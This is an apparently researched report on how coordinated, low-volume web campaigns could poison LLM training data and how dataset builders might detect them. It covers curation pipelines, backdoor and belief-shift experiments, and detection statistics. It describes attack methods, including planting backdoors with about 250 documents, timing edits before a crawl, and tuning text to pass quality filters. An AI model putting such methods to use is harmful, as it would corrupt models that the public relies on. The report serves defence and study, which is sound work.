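# Detecting coordinated low-volume content across many web domains when building training datasets

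## How web pages become training data, and where a distributed campaign can enter

Large language models learn from text, much of it from the public web. Developers usually start from a crawl, a stored collection of web pages fetched by a program. The main public one comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited on Common Crawl's *About* page, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

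Anyone can publish on the web, so outsiders have a way to influence a model through its training data. Poisoning means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input. Belief manipulation needs no trigger and changes what the model tells every user about a subject, such as which of two car makers it favours.

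Some actors publish in bulk. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found roughly 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl. A dataset builder who knows about a site like that can block it with one line. A low-volume campaign is harder to filter out because one actor puts only a few documents on each of many domains. No single page or site looks unusual, so a detector has to find the connection between them. Researchers have long studied similar problems, including coordinated social media accounts, link spam (pages that exist to raise other pages' search rankings) and networks of websites with one hidden owner. It is much less clear whether their methods work on crawl data, which lacks some of the evidence those methods rely on.

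### From a live page to a stored record

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. Its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) counts 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts and 33.1 million domains, an average of about 65 pages per domain. (A domain is a registered name such as example.org; a host is one server name under it, such as blog.example.org.) Around 0.7 billion of the August addresses, a third of the total, had not appeared in any earlier crawl, so being new does not make a page stand out.

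The crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that lists which pages on a site crawlers should not fetch. It also ranks addresses by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's link structure, so it presumably visits a new domain with no inbound links later, or not at all. The crawler fetches raw HTML without running scripts. DFRLab spot-checked Common Crawl's copies of pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms whose sites load their articles through JavaScript, and found that the article text was missing. An attacker who wants to reach a model through this route therefore needs pages that include their text in the HTML.

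Common Crawl's *Get Started* page describes the three kinds of file that a crawl produces. WARC files hold the server's full response, including HTML and headers, along with the time of the fetch and the server's IP address. WAT files hold metadata computed from that response, such as the list of links on the page. WET files hold plain text and little else. In the August release, they take up 5.8 TiB compressed, against 84.8 TiB for the WARC files. The WARC archive is append-only, so if a site owner deletes a spam comment after the crawler's visit, the comment stays in the stored copy.

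### From a stored record to training text

A curation pipeline is the series of steps that turns a crawl into training text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports document counts for nearly every step. The pipeline started with 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. An extraction program pulled the running text from the HTML. A blocklist then removed spam and adult addresses, and simple rules removed pages that were too short or too long, or that had too many symbols, too much repetition or too many common spam phrases. A language classifier kept only English pages. About 15% of the documents, 38.8 billion, remained.

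Deduplication began with exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents. Removing them left 12.8 billion. The builders then looked for near-duplicates, documents whose wording largely overlaps that of another. The usual tool is MinHash, which condenses each document into a short list of numbers so that two documents that share many word sequences will probably share some numbers too. The builders kept the most recently crawled copy from each group of near-duplicates, which left 9.8 billion documents. Finally, they searched within documents for passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred elsewhere and trimmed the repeats.

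The remaining 9.7 billion documents contain about 8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Classifiers sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality grades. The quality classifier was trained with chat transcripts and explanatory answers as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. Documents with low grades were left out of the final mix, while the best could be included up to seven times. A poisoned document that reads like a clear, helpful answer might therefore be included several times.

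Other pipelines arrange the same steps differently. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) began with 184.9 billion documents and removed exact copies first. Filtering and deduplication left 6.4 billion, from which they drew a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. They added a step that compares documents by meaning as well as wording. Commercial builders may also start from pages that outsiders cannot inspect. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of 245 billion raw pages from third-party suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl. Its web text, excluding non-English pages, shrank from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion.

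### Three ways to hold the pages

An attacker can register new domains. The attacker then controls the text, the HTML and when the pages are published, and can keep them up for as long as they pay. But each registration leaves a record, and a new domain's age (the time since registration, or since a crawl first recorded it) is close to zero.

A campaign can get around the problem of domain age by buying lapsed domains, whose previous owners stopped paying for them. Old links from other sites may still point to these domains. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied such purchases for image datasets distributed as lists of addresses, where a new owner can replace what later users download. With a stored crawl, the purchase affects only the crawler's future visits. Deduplication could still help the buyer. If the buyer restores an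 old article with one paragraph altered, and a pipeline like that of *Olmo 3* matches the two versions, it keeps the newer, altered one.

The attacker can also use sites that belong to other people, either by posting through comments, forums or wiki edits, or by breaking in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and detected a comment system on 3.4% of them, which would still be a large number of pages across a full crawl. A comment enters the pipeline as part of the host page, and filters score the two together, so whether the comment passes depends partly on the page around it. Graf and colleagues also found that the content of paid advertisements does not appear in the text a crawler collects, so advertisements do not offer a similar route. Moderators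 may remove planted text quickly, but an attacker can time it to be collected first. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia's snapshot would reach a given article and edit the article just before.

A campaign that uses this last route is harder to detect. The sites actually belong to different owners, so evidence about who runs them does not reveal the campaign.

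### A campaign of 250 documents

In an invented example that later sections also use, an actor wants future models to say that a particular household water filter removes lead, which it does not. The actor writes 250 documents and publishes each on a different domain over six months. Of these domains, 100 are newly registered, 50 are expired domains that the actor bought, and 100 belong to other people. Each document is a few hundred words long, and no two have the same wording. One is a parent's account of moving into an old house, another is a plumber's list of questions and answers, and a third is a long comment under an article about kitchen repairs. On the 150 domains that the actor controls, the actor surrounds the document with harmless pages about gardening or local history.

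In a second version of the case, the attacker wants to plant a backdoor, so every document also contains the same rare phrase, followed by the output it should trigger. The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments on backdoors, so it may not apply to shifting a belief.

If the August 2026 crawl had included all 250 documents, they would have made up about one page in 8.6 million, and their domains about one domain in 132,000. These shares are the base rates, the proportions of all documents and domains that belong to a campaign before anyone applies a test.

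### What a dataset builder can observe

A coordination signal is a feature shared by several pages or domains that would be unlikely if their operators acted independently. The places to look for one are these:

| Evidence | Where it is | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Text | WET files, or the builder's own extraction | The same claim, rare phrase or reused passage |
| HTML | WARC files | A common page template, or the same advertising or analytics account number |
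| Links | WAT files and published link graphs | Domains that link to one another or to one target |
| Crawl dates | Every record | Domains that first appear within the same few months |
| Server address and headers | WARC files | Common hosting or an identical software set-up |
| Registration and hosting records | Outside the crawl | The same creation date, registrar or earlier server |

An ownership trace is a technical detail, such as an account number that appears on two sites, that suggests the sites have one operator. Much of this evidence disappears early in the pipeline. *CORTEX* (2026) lists the well-known datasets FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC as extracting no page metadata. To search for common operators, a builder has to go back to the WARC files or save the relevant fields before extraction.

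None of these signals is proof. Thousands of unrelated sites use the same hosting company or free template, and registration records often hide the owner behind a privacy service. Isolated domains are also common. Foppiano, an engineer at Common Crawl, reports that 64% of the 121.1 million domains in the link graph for April to June 2026 had no recorded outgoing links.

A crawl contains very little information about who posted a text, and not much more about when. A stored page may show a commenter's display name, but the account behind it, its logins and its IP address are recorded only in the site owner's logs, if the owner keeps any. The crawl date proves only that the text was online by then. If an earlier crawl holds the same page without the text, the builder can narrow the posting time to the interval between the two crawls, which is about a month at best. A page may print its own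 publication date, but the actor chooses that date on the 150 domains it controls. Without account records or precise posting times, the builder can't use methods that look for accounts posting within seconds of each other.

### Why page-by-page filters miss the campaign

Most filters in a curation pipeline work on one document at a time. Such a filter is a function *f* that scores document *x*, and the pipeline keeps *x* if *f*(*x*) is above some threshold. A document in the water-filter campaign would get the same score if the other 249 did not exist, so tuning the function or the threshold cannot make the filter detect that the 250 documents belong together. The filter can detect only something odd within a single document, and the actor has taken care to write ordinary pages.

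Better quality classifiers don't change this, because they measure how well a text is written rather than whether it is accurate, so a well-written false claim can still pass. Li and colleagues examined what their model-based filter rejected and found mainly garbled text, broken sentences and noise rather than factual errors. Several of the filters are also public, and Graf and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker can run them. The attacker can then score each draft before publishing it and rewrite the ones that fail.

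Blocklists exclude whole sites, but only those already identified. Deduplication is the one standard step that compares documents with each other, and it removes most of the copies when a campaign reuses its text. If all 250 documents were identical, a pipeline like that of *Olmo 3* would reduce them to one. If they were nearly identical, about 32 would survive, because *Olmo 3* split its collection into 32 parts and searched for near-duplicates within each part. This estimate assumes the split was random. In both cases, the remaining text moves on through the pipeline with no warning that dozens or hundreds of domains had carried it. Wide copying isn't suspicious in itself, either. *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which documents with more copies tended to be of higher quality.

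The actor in the example has avoided copying, so only a comparison by meaning could still link the documents. The method in *CuraWeb* turns each document into a vector and adds penalty points for every close neighbour, so it removes a document only when several others resemble it. Li and colleagues built it for pages such as salary calculators that differ only in the name of the state, and it ignores any pair whose similarity is below 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. A plumber's list of answers and a parent's story about an old house may well fall below that threshold, even though both end by recommending the same filter.

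## Experiments on how little poison is needed and how much survives filtering

The size of the water-filter campaign, 250 documents, matters a lot for detection, because an attacker could plausibly spread a few hundred documents thinly enough to go unnoticed. If an attacker instead needed a fixed share of the training data, say one document in a thousand, poisoning a corpus the size of *Olmo 3*'s would take almost ten million documents, and it is hard to see how anyone could spread that many without being noticed.

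In most of the experiments, researchers write poisoned documents, mix them directly into clean training text at random positions, train a model from scratch and see what it does. This shows what poison does once it is in the training data. Fewer people have studied how much poison from the web gets that far.

### A count instead of a percentage

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually counted to measure its size). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to turn the models from text predictors into chatbots. The first stage was instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and the second was preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

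Three of their four attacks still had an effect after the clean training. One trigger made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, and a third attack, with no trigger, biased it towards one product over another or towards a false fact. The fourth, meant to switch off safety refusals, failed even before the clean training because the models never learned to answer harmful requests coherently. The researchers tried lower doses only for the gibberish backdoor, which survived at 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens.

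All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not show whether the poison's share of the data or the number of poisoned documents mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Including some extra variation in the amount of clean text and three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models.

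Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of what it wrote next. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 documents, the rise ended above 200 for models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, and this difference in share had almost no effect on the result.

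Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a second backdoor, which made the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia switch from English to German. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model was trained on. In one variant, they used batches that consisted entirely of poison, and planting the backdoor reliably took four batches of 1,024 documents, or about 4,100 in total. A scattered campaign would probably need fewer, because concentrated poison is less efficient and the learning rate was low. The number needed is therefore not always 250, but for a given behaviour it stays roughly constant as the clean data grows.

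The finding also covers only planted behaviours. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage, which is how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when part of its training data is corrupt. The damage followed a power law, roughly *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who only wants to make models worse overall therefore has to add more poison as the corpus grows.

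### Harder behaviours and later training

The 250-document figure is for teaching a model to produce gibberish, which is about the easiest thing to teach it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the figure does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable) steal data on command.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tried something closer to that. Their backdoor causes a model that operates a computer to run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then gave them a full course of clean tuning. With 0.1% poison and an ordinary-looking string as the trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. But 0.1% is a very large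 dose, around half a million documents at the length they used. When they tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string as the trigger, success fell to 1.4%. That figure is mostly noise, since it comes from a single training run and is higher than the 0.8% they got with 20 times as much poison. Still, this behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents.

The other open question is whether a small backdoor survives later training. When Souly and colleagues tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the language-switch backdoor almost disappeared. They write that they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. But the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived both kinds of tuning with about a million tokens of poison, a little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in 250 of Souly's documents. So for gibberish, at least, the figure of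 250 documents looks right to within a small factor.

Nobody has shown that Souly's result holds at frontier scale. Later experiments that trained poisoned models from scratch used smaller models than Souly's largest. The attack by Hu and colleagues got stronger with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, so there is no obvious reason to expect large models to be safer.

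### From a comment box to the training set

All of these researchers put their poison straight into the training data. Graf and colleagues asked how much of it would have got there through the comment sections of other people's websites. They split the journey into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

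= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first factor is the share of crawled pages on which they detected comments, 3.4%. For the second, they took stored copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with short questions and answers (37.5 words on average), and ran an extraction program that the builders of *Olmo 3* also used. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then applied the *Olmo 3* filters. Of the extracted pages, 28.8% passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% of the extracted pages passed all three.

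An attacker who wants *n* documents in the final dataset has to try *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the probability of inclusion. For 250 documents that is 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. (The paper's introduction gives *p* as 0.15%, which would make it 167,000, and Graf and colleagues themselves speak of 100,000 to 1 million.)

The 190,000 pages are drawn at random from a crawl, and 96.6% of them have no comment section, so the attacker posts only about 6,300 comments. Of these, about 4,500 survive extraction and 250 survive the filters.

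An attacker might have to go through more pages than this. The 3.4% includes pages where only registered users can comment. In a separate count in the same paper, about 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account. If that share holds generally, an attacker without accounts would have to go through about 820,000 pages. The researchers also did not post anything on live websites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters. It also assumes that the crawler revisits the page after the comment appears. However, a real attacker would not choose pages at random, which could reduce the number needed.

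A bigger problem with combining the two results is that they come from different kinds of text. The 250 figure comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish, while the 5.5% figure comes from fluent comments of about 50 tokens. Together, 250 such comments contain around 12,500 tokens, a thirtieth of the poisoned text Souly's models were trained on. A comment full of random characters would be closer to Souly's documents, but a quality filter or a moderator is much more likely to remove it. So 190,000 attempts is an estimate for getting 250 pages into the data, and it may well be too low for planting a backdoor.

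The filters remove most pages, and planted comments make only a small difference. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The simple rules and the language filter together kept 11.6% of the poisoned pages, while the same two steps kept about 15% of everything in the *Olmo 3* pipeline. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite its comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival, presumably because other people wrote most of the text on the page.

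An attacker who controls the whole page can get much more past the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected the output of tools that opponents of AI already run against crawlers. It found errors in 66.5% of the samples from one tool that serves computer code. A public pipeline for code accepted 93.6% of the samples, against 95.0% of real code. Other tools, known as tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text survived filtering at first, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%.

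The survival rate can therefore be 5.5% or over 90%, depending on the format and the pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also reports a real case in which such content reached a published training dataset. Common Crawl contained 564 documents from three such sites, and FineWeb, the training dataset, contained one tarpit page. Because only three sites were involved, they would be easy to block.

### Changing what a model recommends

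The evidence is thinner for attacks meant to shift a belief, which is the goal of the actor in the water-filter example. Graf and colleagues tested such attacks with three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one company, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test. A model's score is the share of test questions on which it gives a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored a little over 50%.

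They report the poison as a percentage of the training tokens. Since each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, it is easy to convert this to an absolute amount:

| Model size (parameters) | Poison rate | Poison tokens, approx. | Shift before tuning (points) | Shift after instruction tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
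| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the shift follows the absolute amount of poison fairly closely. A small model and one eleven times its size moved by about the same number of points after seeing about as many poisoned tokens, although their poisoning rates differed by a factor of ten. This looks like Souly's result, for a quite different sort of poison. But here the shift grows gradually, with no sharp threshold, and levels off at just under 20 points.

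Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, and it removed more in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the 709-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15% of their shift, while the smallest model kept about 40%. The remaining shift in the large models is two or three points on 60 test questions, which could be chance. The largest model kept none of its shift when the planted text had no "Q:" and "A:" labels and so looked most like ordinary prose.

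Zhang, Rando and colleagues got a different result. Their models, which had up to 7 billion parameters, still showed a consistent bias after both instruction tuning and preference training. More poison per comparison does not explain the difference. They spread 100 million poisoned tokens over 100 comparisons, about a million each if divided evenly, while the single comparison in the last row of the table had 52 million. The two teams used different tuning data, which may be the reason, but neither tested this.

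If each of the 250 documents about the water filter makes the false claim once or twice, together they are equivalent to perhaps 12,500 to 25,000 tokens of Graf's poison, which is below the smallest dose in the table. Based on these numbers, the campaign would barely affect a model, and the actor would need thousands of documents. But both teams chose mostly famous subjects. There is a lot of clean text about Boeing to counteract the poison, and probably very little about one brand of household water filter. None of these experiments tested an obscure subject, where a small campaign should be most likely to succeed.

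### Poison that does not contain the message

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a poisoned document does not strictly need to contain what it is meant to teach, although every one described so far has. The aim was benign: to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens and both absent from the dataset, and later checks whether the suspected model completes the prompt with the response.

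The method relies on how training works. Each text that a model trains on pushes its parameters in some direction, called the gradient. The researchers first computed the direction in which the secret would push the parameters if the model trained on it. Then they searched for other sequences of tokens that push in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(*g*_secret, *g*_poison),

where each *g* is a gradient and the cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical. A model that trains on enough of these sequences moves towards the secret without seeing it. It worked on models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. In one experiment the dose was 0.003% of what appears to have been 5 billion tokens, which comes to about 300 insertions of 512 tokens each, so the number of documents is again in the hundreds.

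A detector that groups documents by a shared claim or trigger phrase would miss this attack, because the poisoned text contains neither. For now the attack is not a serious worry for crawl data. The attacker has to know the target model's architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and has to train a model of their own. The resulting sequences also look like jumbled word fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier over them, and it marked every one as low quality. They think further work could make the sequences less conspicuous.

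Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Pretraining Seeding(SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training*, describe an attacker much like the one in the water-filter example, who scatters small, harmless-looking fragments over many websites and waits for a crawler. This attack, which they call PermaFrost, is the closest match in this literature to a low-volume campaign, but their experiments use much more explicit poison than scattered fragments. They call a direct study at the scale of pretraining "effectively infeasible" (although Souly and Zhang had both trained poisoned models from scratch at similar sizes) and instead fine-tune six existing models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data pairs each harmful request with a refusal, and the same request plus a trigger with a harmful answer.

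Even so, the backdoor was weak. The trigger turned a refusal into compliance in 12% to 24% of test cases, depending on the model. In three of the six models, it more often turned compliance into a refusal. The percentages appear to be counts out of 33 prompts, which is too few for any of these differences to mean much.

Kumar and colleagues also assert that dataset builders would find the scattered content hard to detect or filter. This may be true, but the main text reports no test of it, with no seeded websites, crawl or filter. Graf's simulation is much more useful evidence on whether a campaign would get past a curation pipeline.

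### What a detector has to catch

For a gibberish backdoor, the experiments give a detector a target. 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a detector does not have to find everything. If *N* poisoned documents would otherwise reach the training data, it has to remove all but 100 of them, which takes a recall of

1 − 100/*N*.

To reach the cut-off, the detector needs a recall (the share of the campaign's documents it finds) of 60% for *N* = 250, 80% for 500, and 99% for 10,000. Hu and colleagues write that filters need near-perfect recall, which is true against an attacker with thousands of documents to spare. But such an attacker is also easier to find, since each additional document is one more that the detector might connect to the rest. There is no such cut-off for beliefs. The effect grows with the dose, so removing half of the documents should do some good.

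These figures assume that the threshold for gibberish applies to other backdoors, which it probably doesn't. Harder behaviours seem to need thousands of documents or more, which helps the defender. A detector that can find a group of 250 documents should therefore catch most of the attacks that researchers have shown to work, apart from a possible campaign on an obscure subject.

Where the detector runs in the pipeline also matters. In Graf's scenario, 250 poisoned pages in the finished dataset correspond to about 6,300 in the raw crawl. A detector that runs on the raw crawl has many more connections to find and can still use the HTML and server records, but it also has to read a huge number of pages that the filters would have removed. The increase in poisoned pages may be much smaller when the attacker controls the pages. If 92% of them survive filtering, as with the adjusted tarpit text,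 250 in the dataset correspond to only about 270 in the raw crawl, and the main reason to run the detector early is the extra evidence in the HTML and server records.

After extraction, it can be impossible to tell where an article ends and its comments begin. Separating them requires the HTML, so it has to happen during or before extraction. Graf and colleagues suggest removing the comments or filtering them separately during extraction, and comparing successive copies of a page to find recently added user text. They have not tested either idea.

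## Theory of finding a small coordinated group among billions of pages

A filter that deleted every page would have 100% recall, so a recall target means little without a limit on how many harmless pages the filter deletes. That limit is hard to meet because 250 documents are a tiny share of a crawl.

### The base rate

Suppose a page filter finds 80% of the campaign's pages and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags one harmless page in a thousand. In the August 2026 crawl of 2.14 billion pages, it would flag 200 of the 250 campaign pages and about 2.14 million harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the filter's precision, the chance that a flagged page really belongs to the campaign. With C for "belongs to the campaign" and F for "flagged", it is

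P(C | F) = P(F | C) P(C) / [P(F | C) P(C) + P(F | not C) P(not C)]

= 200 / (200 + 2,140,000) ≈ 0.0093%,

or about one flagged page in 10,700. Perfect recall would only improve this to one in 8,600. To be right half the time, the filter would need a false positive rate of about one in 10.7 million.

Security researchers have faced the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even if the detector catches every break-in and raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. If it catches only 70% of break-ins, the share of alarms that are true drops from 66% to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more than recall. Break-in records make up one in 50,000 records in this example,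 a base rate about 170 times higher than the water-filter campaign's.

Identifying pages in a small language is a real example of searching crawl data for a rare group. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a training dataset covering more than a thousand languages, reports that language classifiers do much worse on the web than on balanced test sets. A small language may have so few pages that misclassified pages from a large, closely related language outnumber them. The misclassified pages sometimes made up more than 90% of what the classifier collected for the small language.

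Checking domains instead of pages helps somewhat. Among 33.1 million domains, a filter with the same error rates would flag 33,100 harmless ones and 200 from the campaign, so about one flagged domain in 167 would belong to the campaign.

### Why a group can stand out when its members do not

Suppose one domain in a million has a certain odd line in its HTML by chance. In the August crawl, that would be about 33 domains. If the actor's 150 domains have it too, the total is 183. That total wouldn't look wrong, because the builder can only learn how common the line is by counting it in the same crawl.

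If a second feature is as rare as the first and independent of it, the expected number of domains with both is 33.1 million × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.00003. Chance could not then plausibly explain a group of 150 domains that share both.

A real detector does not know which two features to look for, so it has to allow for every combination. The 33.1 million domains form about 548 trillion pairs. Suppose that each feature can take a million equally common values, and that the actor has carelessly left the same two values on all 150 domains:

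| Two domains match on | Pairs that match by chance | Pairs within the campaign | Share of matches from the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 548 million | 11,175 | 1 in 49,000 |
| Both features | 548 | 11,175 | 95% |

Groups of three are even safer evidence. Three unrelated domains would match on both features in only about one crawl in 165.

These results depend on multiplying the two probabilities, which is valid only if the features are independent, and on the web they often aren't. One website package may both write the odd HTML line and choose the server setting, in which case the second feature adds no information. Even a weak dependence produces many more chance matches. If unrelated domains that match on the first feature also match on the second 1% of the time, instead of one time in a million, then 5.5 million pairs match on both by chance, and the campaign's share of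 matching pairs falls from 95% to 0.2%.

A connection between sites can be harmless even when chance has been ruled out. A web design agency might build sites for 40 dentists with one template, one analytics account and much the same text about gum disease. Those sites have a common operator, and statistics can establish that they are connected, but a dataset builder needs other evidence to tell the agency from an attacker.

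For the 100 domains in the example that belong to other people, the builder has only the text as evidence, but looking at one subject at a time could improve the odds of finding the campaign. If 750 pages outside the campaign discuss the same water filter, the campaign accounts for one in four pages on that subject, compared with one in 8.6 million overall. But the builder has no reason to pick this subject out of millions, and many pages outside the campaign may repeat the manufacturer's advertising.

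### Adding up weak evidence

Sometimes campaign pages share no strong features to match, and each page is only slightly odd. Statisticians have studied whether many faint oddities can be detected together. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) begins with a story from John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague explains that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

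Their method, called higher criticism, makes the colleague's comparison at many significance levels and keeps the largest standardised excess:

HC = max over α of √*n* × (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

where *n* is the number of tests. Donoho and Jin analysed a model in which most scores follow a standard normal distribution and a small fraction ε come from the same distribution shifted upwards by μ standard deviations. If ε = *n*^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary between detectable and undetectable lies at

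μ = √(2(β − 1/2) ln *n*).

As *n* grows, every method fails below this boundary. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without anyone having to tell it ε or μ.

For 250 pages among 2.14 billion, β is about 0.743 and the boundary is 3.2 standard deviations. For 250 domains among 33.1 million, the boundary is 2.5. Both figures are too optimistic, because the theorem describes the limit as *n* goes to infinity, and Donoho and Jin warn that the sample size needed near the boundary can be enormous. By a direct count for the page case, a shift of 3.2 would leave about two ordinary pages and fewer than one campaign page scoring above 6, so there would be nothing to notice. With a shift of 4.5, about 17 campaign pages would score above 6, along with the same two ordinary pages. The practical limit is therefore somewhere around 4, and at that shift a builder could also identify some of the campaign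 pages and use them as a starting point for finding the rest.

But a shift of 4.5 means that a typical campaign page is odder than all but one in 300,000 ordinary pages, and the water-filter documents are far less odd than that.

Scores for pairs are more promising. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) simulated 1,000 variables, a few of which were weakly correlated, and measured each variable 500 times. The hidden groups ranged from 5 variables with a correlation of 0.25 to 135 with a correlation of 0.05. Higher criticism detected them satisfactorily, and it did better when applied to all the pairwise correlations than to each variable's single highest one. The equivalent for a crawl would be to test all similarities between domains together, not only each domain's similarity to its nearest neighbour.

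Several of the assumptions behind these results don't hold on the web. Higher criticism requires knowing how ordinary scores are distributed, as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out. The estimate of two ordinary pages above 6 assumes a normal distribution, but real web scores probably have much fatter tails, so the number could be in the thousands. A builder could estimate the distribution from the crawl, but the estimate is least reliable for the extreme scores that matter most. Donoho and Jin's review adds that the plain method can work badly when scores are strongly correlated, as they would be for pages built with the same software. A corrected version exists for some cases where the correlations are known. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) says it's unclear whether the method can be adapted to reach the best possible performance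 when each page has several scores instead of one.

A bigger problem is that higher criticism tests whether anything departs from the ordinary. Spam networks, syndicated news and chains of near-identical shop pages would trigger the test in every crawl, with or without a poisoning campaign.

### Dense groups in a similarity network

The alternative is to build a similarity network, a graph that links domains sharing unusual features, and look for a group with more links among its members than expected. Theorists study a simple version called the planted clique problem. They take a graph of *n* nodes in which each pair is linked with probability 1/2, choose *k* nodes and add every missing link between them, which makes those nodes a clique. The task is to detect the clique.

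In such a graph, chance alone produces cliques of up to about 2 log₂ *n* nodes, which is 50 for 33.1 million domains. Checking every possible group would in principle detect anything clearly larger, but the number of possible groups of 50 domains has 312 digits. Algorithms whose running time grows as a fixed power of *n* are known to work once the group size *k* is around √*n*, or about 5,750 domains. A campaign on 250 domains falls between these sizes, so it is detectable in principle, but nobody has a practical way to detect it.

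Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, lowered the limit to smaller fractions of √*n*, but the running time rises steeply as the fraction shrinks. For a clique of 0.076√*n*, or about 440 domains, their best method takes roughly *n*^4.2 steps, which is around 10³¹ for this crawl. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm works for cliques that grow more slowly than √*n*. This remains a conjecture, but cryptographers trust it enough to have based a public-key encryption scheme on it (*Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, 2026).

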